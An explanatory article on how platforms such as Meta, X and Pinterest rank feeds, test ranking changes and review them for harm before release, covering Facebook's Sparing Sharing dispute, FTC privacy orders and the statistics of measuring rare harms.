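# How platforms review the harms of engagement-optimising ranking changes before release

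## How a feed is ranked and how a change reaches users

Social media platforms choose what each person sees with recommender systems, software that selects posts, videos, accounts or groups from a very large pool and puts them in order. The companies change this software all the time, and a change that makes people use an app more can also spread more misinformation or hate speech. Large platforms therefore have some procedure for checking changes before release, though the procedures differ widely in who runs them and how much power they have to block a change. Most of what outsiders know about these procedures is about Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, because a whistleblower leaked internal documents and court cases disclosed more. X, formerly Twitter, is the better source on the ranking software itself because it has published much of its code.

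Most of these systems optimise for engagement, meaning measurable user activity such as clicks, watch time, comments, reshares and return visits. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) calls engagement an often effective proxy for what people want, but says it can encourage people to make misleading, sensational or outrageous material. A company may care more about advertising revenue or keeping users over the long term, but neither helps software choose which post to show one person right now. Arvind Narayanan, in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), says platforms rely on engagement mainly because every post in a feed yields feedback almost at once. Ranking also benefits platforms by increasing use. A Facebook employee wrote in a 2018 presentation that "usage and engagement immediately drops" wherever the company switches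 ranking off. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published the presentation from leaked company documents in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*.

### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

Scoring every post on a platform for every user would take far too long, so the software first gathers a few hundred or a few thousand candidate posts that might suit the user. On X, these come from one component that holds recent posts from accounts the user follows and another that searches the rest of the platform for posts that resemble what the user has engaged with before.

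A machine-learning model then predicts what this user would do with each candidate. It uses records of past behaviour, and Narayanan summarises its logic as predicting from how similar users engaged with similar posts. The model outputs a probability for each kind of action. X (2026) listed fifteen actions in the notes that accompanied its code in May, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

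The next step turns the probabilities into a single ranking score:

> score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of action)

Staff choose the weights, and the weights fix how much one kind of action counts against another. Take two invented posts. The model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment. With both weights at 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and B scores 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07, so A goes first. Now raise the comment weight to 15. A scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25, B scores 0.04 + 0.45 = 0.49, and B goes first. The posts are the same and so are the predictions. For this pair the order flips when the comment weight passes 3, which means that a move from 2 to 4 matters and a move from 15 to 30 does not. (Real probabilities tend to be lower than these. On most platforms, Narayanan reports, users engage with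 fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them.)

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog analysis of the code X released in August 2026, found actual weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post. The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that this particular viewer will take that action. It does not count the likes or reports a post already has, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their weight must be large to have any influence. With X's weights for likes and replies, post B above would score 0.17, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report would subtract 0.234 and push the score below zero.

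Platforms also use filters and demotions to correct the ranking. Filters remove posts such as duplicates, spam, gore and posts from blocked accounts. Demotions lower a post's ranking score so that fewer people see it. Platforms use demotion heavily for borderline content, which they have no grounds to remove because it comes close to breaking their rules but doesn't break them. Many demotions depend on another model's estimate, such as the likelihood that a post is hate speech. In the example, a demotion that halves B's score from 0.49 to 0.245 puts it just below A's 0.25.

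A demotion can reduce a post's reach much more than it reduces the post's score. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network while cutting the chance that each user would see it. A 10% cut hardly changed the post's reach, but a 20% cut reduced it tenfold because the post stopped spreading from one circle of users to the next. He attaches no importance to the exact figures, but on real platforms too, the effect of a demotion can't be predicted from its size.

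X adjusts a post's score after the sum. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and later ones keep less, down to a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%. A separate set of visibility rules decides whether a post may appear, and it contains 26 more checks for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow than for posts from followed accounts. A post can therefore be excluded from recommendations and still reach the author's followers.

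In *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers told Engadget that an earlier version of the code, published in January 2026, did little to help anyone understand how the platform works. The August release went further by including the weights, but outsiders still cannot confirm that X's servers use the same ones.

### Kinds of ranking change

A ranking change is any alteration to a recommender's objective, weights, models, inputs, filters or surfaces that changes what people see. The main kinds are these:

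- A new objective replaces the thing the system maximises. YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails, and then moved to expected watch time. Facebook rebuilt its News Feed in 2018 around a measure it called meaningful social interactions.
- New weights keep the same predicted actions and alter how much each one counts, as in the example of posts A and B.
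- A retrained model leaves the formula and the weights alone but produces different probabilities, because engineers have given it newer data, other inputs or a different design.
- A new surface puts recommendations where users did not have them before, for instance by adding strangers' videos to a feed of friends' posts.
- A removed demotion lets a class of posts compete at full score again.

A new objective or a new surface is hard to miss because executives announce it and users complain about it. Instagram had to reverse part of its shift towards recommended posts in 2022. The other kinds of change can look like maintenance. A weight is one number in a configuration file, and companies revise such numbers often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out when Twitter first published its formula in 2023. X's later releases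 include such revisions. Mick, a user who keeps a running commentary on the code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, traced the weight for a predicted "not interested" tap from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December, through three intermediate values. The penalty on posts a viewer is likely to reject therefore rose 29% in about four months.

In July 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced "a small tweak" that made people's posts more visible to accounts that follow them and that they follow back. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes his explanation that the ranking software had lacked data on these mutual follows. As a result, he said, users saw fewer friends among their replies, and the reply section felt "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize". In the version X published in August, the reply weight is 20 for an original post by a mutual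 follow and 5 for other posts.

Retraining is even easier to overlook, since an engineer may not change the ranking formula at all, but it can introduce patterns that nobody chose. Narayanan recalls that Black users of Netflix complained of seeing film thumbnails that featured minor Black characters. Netflix replied that it did not ask users for their race. He argues that both could be true, because a model that personalises by viewing history can infer something close to race from that history. This matters more as companies rely more on the model. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules from its system, which leaves fewer places where a reviewer could see what the system favours.

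Removing a demotion may be the easiest of these changes to underestimate. An engineer can see it as a clean-up that deletes an old rule and improves engagement slightly. But Narayanan's simulation, run in reverse, suggests that a post that had been reaching only its author's immediate circle could reach ten times as many people.

### The path from proposal to release

Companies name and order the steps differently, and small changes skip some of them. To illustrate the usual path, suppose an engineer proposes raising the comment weight from 1 to 15.

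The engineer starts with offline evaluation, running the new ranking on stored records of past behaviour without showing users the result. This takes few resources and catches gross errors. The engineer can see that posts like B would rise and posts like A would sink, but can't tell how people would respond to the new feed, because the records come from people who saw the old one.

An A/B test supplies that. It is a randomised experiment that compares users who have the change with users who do not. Because users are assigned to the groups by chance, a difference between the groups beyond ordinary noise is an effect of the change. The engineer might learn within days that users with the new ranking comment more and open the app more often. Software can automate part of this routine by trying variants on users and shifting towards the ones that perform better.

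Alongside the target, the team watches guardrail metrics, which must not worsen by more than a set amount for the change to be released. A guardrail for the comment weight might be that user reports per thousand views rise by no more than 1%. Guardrails protect only against harms that someone thought to measure, and setting the limit means deciding how much harm to accept.

The next step is launch review, in which people or software decide whether a tested change may be released. The leaked Facebook documents show the kinds of changes involved, many of which users would never hear about. Cameron and colleagues list notes headed "[LAUNCH]", including one on reducing the influence of angry reactions, alongside reports on experiments with reshares and troll-like comments and a discussion of whether stickers in comments should have less weight.

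An approved change normally reaches users in stages, perhaps 1%, then 10%, then everyone. This limits the damage from a crash or an obvious fault and gives staff time to reverse the change, but it does little to reveal problems that take months to develop.

To measure lasting and cumulative effects, a company can keep a holdout, a group of users who don't receive one or more changes for a long time. Facebook ran one on relevance ranking in 2018 and surveyed the people in it. Narayanan reports that in another long-running test, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. A team that stopped after two weeks would have released the change as a success. Holdouts cost money because they withhold supposed improvements from real users, and companies reserve such long tests for a few important decisions. X's published code contains a related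 mechanism that withholds a fixed percentage of pairings between posts and viewers for experiments, with the percentage set to zero by default.

### Early benefits and late harms

The comment-weight proposal would arrive at launch review with its benefit already measured, because the A/B test records comments and visits. The evidence of harm would be weaker, mostly because of how the test works. Some harms appear quickly. If people dislike the new feed, they hide posts, block authors or stay away the next day, and Narayanan thinks companies are good at catching this. Other harms are rare, and a test of ordinary size may include too few cases to distinguish a real increase from chance.

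Someone may enjoy an app for six months before concluding that it has done them no good. By then the company has released many other changes, and nobody can tell which change was responsible unless a test ran the whole time.

The hardest harms to measure are those to people outside the test. An A/B test relies on the assumption that what happens to one user does not depend on which version another user has. False claims about an election break that assumption. People who see more of them may enjoy them and stay, while the harm falls on voters in both groups and on people who have never opened the app. The two groups can then look alike however much damage the change does, so a test on individual users will not reveal it. A company could instead randomise whole cities or countries and compare those, so Narayanan goes somewhat too far in concluding that measuring such harm is impossible even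 in theory.

Creators add to the gap between test results and the effects of a full release. A publisher has little reason to write more divisive posts when only 1% of its audience has a feed that rewards comments. Once the whole audience has that feed, the publisher has a real incentive to write them, and no pre-release test could have included those posts.

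## Who reviews a change and who can stop it

In February 2023, Meta answered written questions from US senators after a hearing on social media algorithms. Meta (2023) said that "many changes" go through an Integrity Review, in which staff from several departments judge a proposed change on "integrity criteria" before launch. Integrity is the company's word for work against misinformation, hate speech, spam and similar harms. The criteria include possible effects on prevalence, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. Meta also places integrity staff inside the groups that build its apps, where they can give advice while engineers are still developing a change.

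Meta said that many changes are reviewed, but did not explain which are exempt. It wrote that new apps and features have to meet a set of integrity standards. These standards presumably cover a new surface for recommendations, but may or may not cover a new ranking weight or a retrained model. Meta also did not say who sits on the review, or whether they can refuse a launch or only advise against it.

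Senator Chris Coons asked Meta how it resolves tensions between its main goals and its integrity metrics, and who makes those decisions. Meta replied that its process aims at "building the best app over the long term" and that safety and security are an important part of how it assesses an app. It came closest to a rule when it said it would not consider a team successful if the team's changes increased both engagement and problematic content. That standard is for judging a team after a launch, and it doesn't specify who would have stopped the launch.

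Some changes have to be exempt from committee review because there are too many to discuss. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) describes an internal platform that let Facebook engineers with little AI experience train and release a model within days. By mid-2016 they had trained more than a million models on it. Krishna Gade, who managed news feed engineering from 2016 to 2018, told Hao that teams tested a new model on a small share of users and measured likes, comments and shares. If engagement fell too far, they dropped the model. Otherwise they released it and kept monitoring those measures. This routine doesn't require anyone to discuss harm unless someone singles out the change for a closer look.

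### "Eat Your Veggies"

Changes meant to reduce harm got much more human attention. For much of 2017 and 2018, a Facebook task force called Common Ground studied whether the platform was polarising its users and what the company could do about it. New integrity teams across the company worked against fake news, spam and clickbait. In *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) traced what happened to their proposals, using internal documents and interviews with people who knew the work.

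Chris Cox, then chief product officer, backed Common Ground. The team focused on reducing the vilification of opponents rather than policing opinions or trying to change beliefs. Its proposals were fairly mild. One would have let moderators open a temporary subgroup for an argument, such as a fight about vaccinations between two members of a parenting group. Another would have recommended a wider range of groups than users would ordinarily come across. Even so, the team warned in mid-2018 that its proposals might lower engagement, and called some of them "antigrowth".

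A significant integrity change to the ranking needed approval from engineering managers and from the public policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. Staff nicknamed the process "Eat Your Veggies". If the departments could not agree, they presented their different views to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. In practice, an objection from public policy or communications could end a project before it reached him. Negative reviews by the policy team ended work on a system for classifying hyperpolarised content, and the Eat Your Veggies process stopped a plan to suppress political clickbait more than other clickbait.

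Joel Kaplan, the head of policy and a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, played a central part in this vetting. He became more involved in ranking decisions after 2016, when Facebook faced allegations that it had suppressed conservative outlets in its trending news, which an internal review did not substantiate. Kaplan's concern about bias had some basis in the data. The integrity teams had found a larger network of accounts and publishers on the far right than on the far left, so even a rule against clickbait headlines affected conservative posts more than liberal ones overall.

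Kaplan said in an interview that he had approved some of the changes and that he had blocked others to try to "instill some discipline, rigor and responsibility into the process". Lindsey Shepard, a former product-marketing director who helped set up the meetings, said they arose from a reasonable concern that overzealous engineers might let their politics influence the platform. She said engineers who were used to autonomy "maybe over-rotated a bit" after the 2016 election.

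A handful of like-minded engineers can write a demotion rule that affects millions of posts without anyone outside noticing, so it makes sense to ask another department for a second opinion. But public policy staff work with politicians and have their own reasons not to offend them. Giving these staff a veto restrains the engineers' politics but lets the company's political interests influence ranking.

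Some Facebook employees objected to the influence of policy staff on launch decisions. Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content* draws on documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. In one from December 2020, an employee wrote that policy staff "commonly veto launches which have significant negative impacts on politically sensitive actors". The employee wanted a firewall like the one media organisations keep between their business and editorial sides. The Irish Times' *Employees pleaded with Facebook to stop letting politicians bend rules* quotes a memo from three months earlier, which said that director-level employees would also prefer to formally exclude political considerations. Facebook's spokesman, Joe Osborne, told Bloomberg that the team in charge of its content rules also takes advice from operations, engineering, human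 rights, civil rights, safety and communications. He did not address who could veto a ranking change.

### The Sparing Sharing decision

Horwitz and Seetharaman follow one ranking change through this process. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, joined Facebook in January 2017 to lead the news feed integrity team. Within a few months he was pushing to reduce the influence of hyperactive users. Because the ranking relied on engagement, someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had more influence over it than someone who interacted with 15. On average, hyperactive accounts were far more partisan than normal ones. Some appeared on the platform for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested they were run by bots or by people working in shifts.

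Uribe's team proposed Sparing Sharing, which would have reduced the spread of content that hyperactive users disproportionately favoured. It would have most affected content popular with the far right and far left, and given users in the middle more influence. Facebook's data scientists also thought it would help against spam and against manipulation of the kind Russia had attempted during the 2016 election. The demotion would have depended only on who was spreading a post, so no one would have had to decide whether the post was false or hateful.

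Kaplan and other senior executives objected. People familiar with his comments said he asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop whose members became super-sharers to promote their cookies. Kaplan later said he did not remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. His concern was reasonable, because a rule that applies regardless of content will affect some harmless enthusiasts. Facebook could have used its own data to estimate how many there were and how much reach they would lose, but Horwitz and Seetharaman report no estimate from either side.

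The dispute went to Zuckerberg, who heard both sides in a short meeting. People briefed on the meeting said he told the team to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80%. He also asked them not to bring him something like that again.

Cutting the weighting by 80% leaves a fifth of the intended strength. If the original rule would have lowered a post's ranking score from 100 to 50, the weakened rule lowers it only to 90. The effect on reach may shrink by more than 80%, because a small cut in visibility made almost no difference to reach in Narayanan's simulation. A company can therefore release a safety measure that is too weak to do much, though it is unknown whether this happened with Sparing Sharing.

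Uribe left Facebook within the year. He said he was frustrated by executives' narrow focus on how integrity changes would affect American politics. Proposals like his hurt conservatives more in the United States, but the opposite was true in other countries. Senator Coons asked Meta about Sparing Sharing in his written questions. In its answer, Meta described its work on the 2020 election and its rules for groups, but did not mention the proposal.

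Facebook did agree to weaker forms of two measures the integrity teams wanted. It would promote news stories that drew engagement from a broad range of users and penalise publishers that repeatedly shared false news. In September 2018, managers told news feed staff that priorities were shifting "away from societal good to individual value". Cox left several months later, and Common Ground disbanded.

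### Whether safety fixes had to prove more

Integrity staff often complained that their changes faced a harder test than changes meant to raise engagement. According to Bloomberg, the leaked documents show that the integrity team consistently faced high barriers to launching anything new and had to explain any potential effect on growth and engagement. *Joel Kaplan’s Policy Team Sways Big Facebook Decisions Like Alex Jones Ban* quotes a departing Facebook researcher who wrote that the company had "prematurely stifled or severely constrained" proposals with strong research behind them, often because it feared how the public and policy stakeholders would respond.

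In Gade's account of the release routine, the engagement test applied even to models meant to catch rule-breaking posts, so a better hate speech detector could fail because it reduced comments. Hao describes no equivalent test that would have stopped an engagement model for increasing hate speech.

Executives may refuse a fix because they value the lost engagement more than the reduction in harm, or because they demand stronger proof of its benefit than they would for an engagement change. These reasons are easy to confuse. For example, a hypothetical fix might cut views of misinformation by 5% and daily visits by 0.5%. If executives reject it but would accept a change that raised both by the same amounts, they consistently value the visits more. But if they reject it because only one experiment supports the 5% figure, and then release an engagement change after one experiment, they are holding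 the fix to a higher standard of proof.

Lost engagement can't explain every refusal. The policy team also blocked a system in its reviews that would have classified hyperpolarised content, which doesn't change anyone's feed by itself. Some of the scrutiny applied beyond safety work. Benton Institute's *Facebook staff complained for years about their lobbyists’ power* reports that significant changes to the news feed and recommendations went through a review that included policy staff, so an engagement change that threatened to upset politicians might have been blocked too. Press accounts are also biased towards blocked safety projects, because employees who worked on them have a reason to go to reporters, while an engineer whose growth experiment failed has little to gain from it.

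To settle the question, a researcher would need Facebook's full record of proposals over some period, including those that teams dropped before review. For each proposal, the record would have to show the measured effects on engagement and harm, the strength of the evidence, which departments had to approve it, and the outcome. The researcher could then compare safety and engagement proposals that had equally good evidence, but no record like this is public.

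The available accounts make it likely that, as the complaint says, major safety changes in those years had to get past several departments as well as the engagement test. It is less clear that reviewers deliberately asked for more proof. Even a neutral standard would probably be harder for safety fixes to meet, because A/B tests measure engagement much better than rare harms.

### Goals, pay and reporting lines

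The people who propose a change already have goals to meet when its review begins. Hao reports that Facebook teams worked to raise L6/7, the fraction of people who had logged in on six of the previous seven days. A team with that target benefits from releasing a change that brings people back, but not from discovering that it also spreads false news. Haugen told reporters that a data scientist might get discouraged from working on a long-term improvement because it could not produce results within three or six months.

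Coons asked Meta which metrics it uses to set its product teams' performance ratings and pay, and whether these include integrity metrics. Meta answered that managers assess people holistically and that no single metric decides the result. It wrote that staff who develop the apps have goals for safety, security, engagement and the prevalence of objectionable content, but it did not say how much each goal counts. If engagement dominates the rating, an engineer with all of these goals will behave much like one with only the engagement goal.

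Reporting lines matter for a similar reason. Integrity staff who work inside a product group can influence a design early, while it is still easy to change. But if they report to the head of that product, they may have to argue against their own boss's launch. Meta did not say in its answers whom its integrity staff report to.

In 2018, after the scandal over the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook users' data, Facebook's chief technology officer asked for a team to examine the societal impact of the company's algorithms. The team later became part of Responsible AI. Hao found that it concentrated on bias, such as software that shows a job advertisement to white people and not to minorities, and never made misinformation or hate speech its main focus. She argues that work on bias suited the company because it helped to avoid regulation that might slow growth.

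Another team, Responsible Innovation, looked for potential harms in new products and updates to existing ones. It had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics specialists. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reports that Meta disbanded the team during a round of cost-cutting, four years after its creation. Meta said it remained committed to the team's objectives and would move most members to other roles. Facebook had already folded its Civic Integrity team, which handled elections and harmful political content, into a larger group in December 2020.

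Facebook executives could slow launches. In October 2021, as Congress held hearings on Haugen's disclosures, the company delayed new products and some work on existing ones while more than a dozen people carried out "reputational reviews". According to Fox Business' *Facebook slows new products for ‘reputational reviews’*, the reviewers checked how critics might attack the products and whether they could harm children.

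### Research review after the emotional contagion study

Facebook created one of its internal reviews in response to public anger over a ranking experiment. For a week in January 2012, the company altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. It left out some posts with positive words for one group and some posts with negative words for another. The chance that a user would miss any such post on a given viewing ranged from 10% to 90%. For control groups, the company left out a comparable share of posts at random.

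Adam Kramer of Facebook and two co-authors published the results in June 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. When the software removed negative posts, the pattern reversed. The effects were tiny, but they supported the idea that emotions can spread through a feed.

Much of the criticism was about consent. The researchers had relied on Facebook's data use policy, which every user accepts when opening an account. Cornell University, where the co-authors had worked on the study, decided that it fell outside its ethics programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma (2014), editor-in-chief of the journal that published the study, accepted that a private company had no obligation to follow the federal rules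 on human research. But Verma called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

That October, Facebook's chief technology officer conceded in *Research at Facebook* that the study would have benefited from review by "a wider and more senior group of people" (Schroepfer, 2014). He announced a panel of senior researchers and staff from engineering, legal, privacy and policy. Two Facebook employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described the later version of the system in a 2016 law review article. The title of Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process* suggests that outsiders had known little about the system until then.

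*Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) describes a process in which an employee first submits a project to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead can quickly approve standard product tests, such as a change to the colour of a button. A study of a particular population or a deeply personal subject goes to a group of five experts in research, ethics, law and policy. Work begins only when the full group agrees that the benefits are clear and that the researchers have dealt with the possible downsides, so on paper any one of the five can stop a study.

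All five were Facebook employees, and the Benton Institute notes that the company declined to name them. When Jackman presented the system at a meeting, Rey Junco of Iowa State University objected, "You need someone on that review board who can't get fired," according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s Rules for Experimenting on You*.

The five reviewers decide whether a study may begin, but not whether the resulting ranking change is released. An A/B test that gives comments more weight in ranking looks like a standard product test, so a research lead could probably approve it alone. An engineer who released the new weight to everyone without a study would have no research proposal to submit for review.

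### Privacy review under the FTC orders

Meta's most formal pre-launch review is a privacy review required by law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, issued a privacy order against Facebook in 2012 and accused the company in 2019 of violating it. The settlement led to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which requires Facebook to conduct a privacy review before it implements "each new or modified product, service, or practice". Reviewers must record their decision, such as approval, conditional approval or rejection. When a change presents a material privacy risk, they must also list the safeguards they knew about but did not adopt, and give the reason for each.

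A compliance officer reports every quarter to the chief executive and to an outside assessor. Facebook can remove the officer or the assessor only if a majority of a committee of independent directors votes for it. Meta has not described any such protection for the people who run its Integrity Review, or any requirement that they record why they rejected a safeguard.

The FTC order covers personal information, not the effects of what people see. The FTC defines "integrity", a word used throughout the order, as protecting information from unauthorised destruction, corruption or falsification. If changing the weight of comments in ranking spreads more hate speech but uses data Facebook already collects for ranking, a privacy reviewer may have no reason to object.

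Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* reports that the company reviews an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month, or about 65 every working day. A team from several departments decides what has to change before launch. Disagreements go to product and policy leaders and ultimately to the chief executive. A further check verifies that engineers have built the protections they agreed to. Privacy also counts in engineers' performance evaluations. Meta is therefore willing to explain who settles privacy disputes and whether privacy affects evaluations, which is roughly what Coons had asked about integrity. Meta has since automated more of its risk review.

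A formal procedure can still work badly. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had failed to establish an effective privacy programme. WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three* (2023) quotes the agency's view that the gaps and weaknesses in the programme "present substantial risks to the public", but heavy redactions hide what they were. The FTC proposed to bar Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme complied with the order, which would give someone outside the company the power to delay a launch.

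### Other platforms

Outsiders know much less about who reviews ranking changes at other companies. Anyone can see in X's published code that a weight has changed, but not who approved the change or whether anyone considered the possible harm. Twitter had a team that studied the harms of its algorithms, but Elon Musk laid off nearly all of it in November 2022, after buying the company that year. Earlier in 2022, Twitter had agreed to privacy reviews of new products in its own settlement with the FTC. As at Meta, that duty concerns users' data and does not require anyone to check whether a ranking change spreads false or hateful posts.

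No public account of a decision at YouTube, TikTok or LinkedIn is as detailed as the one of Sparing Sharing, which names executives and gives their objections and the final decision. The companies describe some of their checks in the risk assessments that EU law requires, but outsiders have few internal documents to compare with those descriptions. It is therefore unclear whether their reviewers have more or less power than Facebook's did.

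## Measuring harm in a test before release

Reviewers need to estimate the harm a ranking change would do. They can use an A/B test for this if the company measures harm the same way in the treatment group, which has the change, and the control group, which does not. Harm is harder to compare than engagement because software logs every click, but a person or other software has to judge whether a post is hateful or false.

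### Labels, reports and surveys

The most direct method is to draw a random sample of views from each group and have people check the posts against the platform's written rules. The share of sampled views that went to rule-breaking posts estimates prevalence. Platforms sample views rather than posts because a hateful post that nobody sees does little damage. Meta told the senators who questioned it that prevalence is its primary measure both internally and publicly. It put the prevalence of hate speech at about 0.02% of views for the third quarter of 2022.

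Prevalence excludes borderline posts and counts a view of a crude insult as much as a view of a call to violence. A low worldwide average can also hide a high rate in one country. Senator Coons asked whether Meta could break the figure down by type of violation, source or country. Meta answered that finer measurement "may often be less accurate". That is true if the number of labels is fixed, but a company can label more views from places it is worried about.

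Human review is slow and expensive, so Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses large language models for most of its labelling. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the daily process in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Software draws a sample in which posts with many views and posts that a safety classifier scores as risky are more likely to be included. A language model then applies the written policy to each post, and human reviewers check a random portion of the labels. To keep the estimate of prevalence unbiased, the software weights each result by the inverse of the post's chance of selection, so a post that was ten times as likely to enter the sample counts a tenth as much. The share of violating posts in the sample is 6 to 11 times higher than with sampling by views alone. Pinterest says the switch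 to language models cut costs by more than a factor of ten.

User reports cost even less and arrive immediately, but many harms go unreported, and people rarely report content they sought out. At Pinterest, prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed reports. A change can also affect reporting without affecting harm, for example by making the report button harder to find.

Surveys can cover posts that break no rule. A company can show people in both groups a post from their feed and ask what they think of it. The answers depend on who responds, and someone who believes a false claim will not flag it as false.

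### The guardrail rule

An estimate of harm from a test always has a margin of error, and a release rule has to take that into account. The strict rule allows a release only if the upper confidence limit of the rise in harm is below a margin that the company fixed before the test:

> estimated rise + 1.96 × standard error < margin

The guardrail in the comment-weight example allows user reports per thousand views to rise by no more than 1%. If a large test finds a rise of 0.4% with a standard error of 0.2%, the upper limit of the confidence interval is about 0.8% and the change passes. If a small test finds the same rise with a standard error of 0.5%, the upper limit is about 1.4% and the change fails.

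A weaker rule blocks a change only when the test shows a statistically significant rise in harm. Under this rule, the change in the small test passes because the confidence interval runs from −0.6% to 1.4% and includes zero. This gives teams a reason to run small tests, since a noisy result is unlikely to be significant. Under the strict rule, a team has to collect enough data to rule out a serious rise.

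Statisticians call the strict version a non-inferiority test and the weak one an inferiority test. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* recommends that teams new to guardrails begin with the weak version, which does not require them to decide how much deterioration to accept. Spotify's own release rule uses the strict version. According to its *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, a change must significantly improve at least one target metric, pass a non-inferiority test on every guardrail, and cause no significant deterioration in any metric. The experiment must also pass quality checks. Spotify attaches required guardrails to the app's home screen, where 58 teams ran 520 experiments in 2025, so that a team cannot leave them out by accident.

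Each extra guardrail gives a harmless change another chance to fail. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. With ten guardrails the chance is 11%. Restoring an 80% chance overall would require about a 98% chance of passing each of the ten, which takes roughly twice as many users. A company that adds guardrails without enlarging its tests will reject many harmless changes, and its engineers will probably argue for fewer guardrails.

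### How many views a rare harm requires

Hate speech is so rare in a typical feed that the strict rule demands enormous samples. The approximate number of labelled views each group needs is

> n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the prevalence and d is the rise the company wants to be able to detect. The figure 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level. The figure 0.84 comes from asking for 80% power, meaning that the test should detect a real rise of this size four times out of five.

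Meta's figure for hate speech prevalence gives a p of 0.0002. A 10% relative rise would take prevalence from 0.02% to 0.022%, so d is 0.00002 and n is about 7.8 million labelled views per group. Only about 1,570 of the views in the control group's sample would be of hate speech. A reviewer who labelled 1,000 posts every working day would need about 30 years to label each group's sample.

Halving the rise that the company wants to detect quadruples the number of labels it needs, so detecting a 5% rise would take about 31 million per group. The formula also assumes that views are independent, but a person who sees one hateful post is more likely than others to see another. If the company labels 100 views per user and the correlation between two views by the same user is 0.05, it needs almost six times as many labels, or about 47 million per group for the 10% rise.

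Weighted sampling makes the problem much smaller. Dobi and colleagues report that with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% in three policy areas. Pinterest keeps the prevalence confidential, so violations in these areas may be much more common than hate speech is at Meta. The figures are also for a single platform-wide measurement, while a review of ranking changes needs a measurement for every group in every test. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that labelling every group in Pinterest's tests every day would take on the order of a billion labels a year for each content category.

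### Classifiers and their errors

Companies use classifiers because they can score every view in every test at almost no extra cost. Their errors matter more for rare harms than for common ones. Suppose a classifier, or any other labeller, performs very well, recognising 90% of hate speech and wrongly flagging only 0.1% of harmless posts. In a feed where hate speech makes up 0.02% of views, it would correctly flag 0.018% of views and wrongly flag about 0.1%. About 85% of the flagged views would be of harmless posts.

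The false alarms also make changes harder to detect. If real prevalence rose by 10%, the flagged share would rise by only 1.5%, from 0.1180% to 0.1198%. To detect that, the company would need to score about 57 million views in each group instead of 7.8 million. A large platform has that many views, but it can subtract the false alarms correctly only if it knows their rate. If that rate differed even slightly between the two groups, the company would mistake the difference for a change in hate speech.

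Pinterest corrects for classifier errors by calibrating the scores. It sorts views into buckets by score and uses the language model's labels to estimate what share of each bucket belongs to the category. For each test group, it then multiplies that share by the fraction of the group's views in the bucket and adds up the results. In an invented example, 1% of low-scoring views, 20% of middling ones and 70% of high-scoring ones belong to the category. If the control group's views split 90%, 8% and 2% across the buckets, its estimated prevalence is 0.9% + 1.6% + 1.4% = 3.9%. A treatment group with a split of 89%, 8% and 3% has an estimated prevalence of 4.6%.

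The system began operating in January 2026 and covers about 100 experiments a day. In one of them, direct labelling found prevalence of 3.83% in the control group and 3.67% in the treatment group, a difference that could easily be chance. The calibrated scores showed a reduction of about 4%, and the daily differences were consistently negative throughout the test. Xu and colleagues treat this as strong evidence of a real effect, but it is somewhat weaker than they suggest, because each group contains the same users every day and an accidental difference between the groups would also recur daily. However, the method correctly found no effect when the team applied it to a redesign of the icon for hiding and reporting posts, which should not have changed what people saw.

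A more serious problem appeared in another experiment, in which Pinterest removed posts that a classifier scored above a threshold and then used the same classifier to measure the result. The calibrated scores showed a 27% drop in prevalence, but direct labelling showed 19%. For a second category, the figures were 36% and 24%. Chance may explain part of the gap, but the gap is also consistent with the ranking filling the empty places with similar posts that the classifier scored lower. A company that demotes posts by a classifier's score should therefore check whether the demotion worked by some other means.

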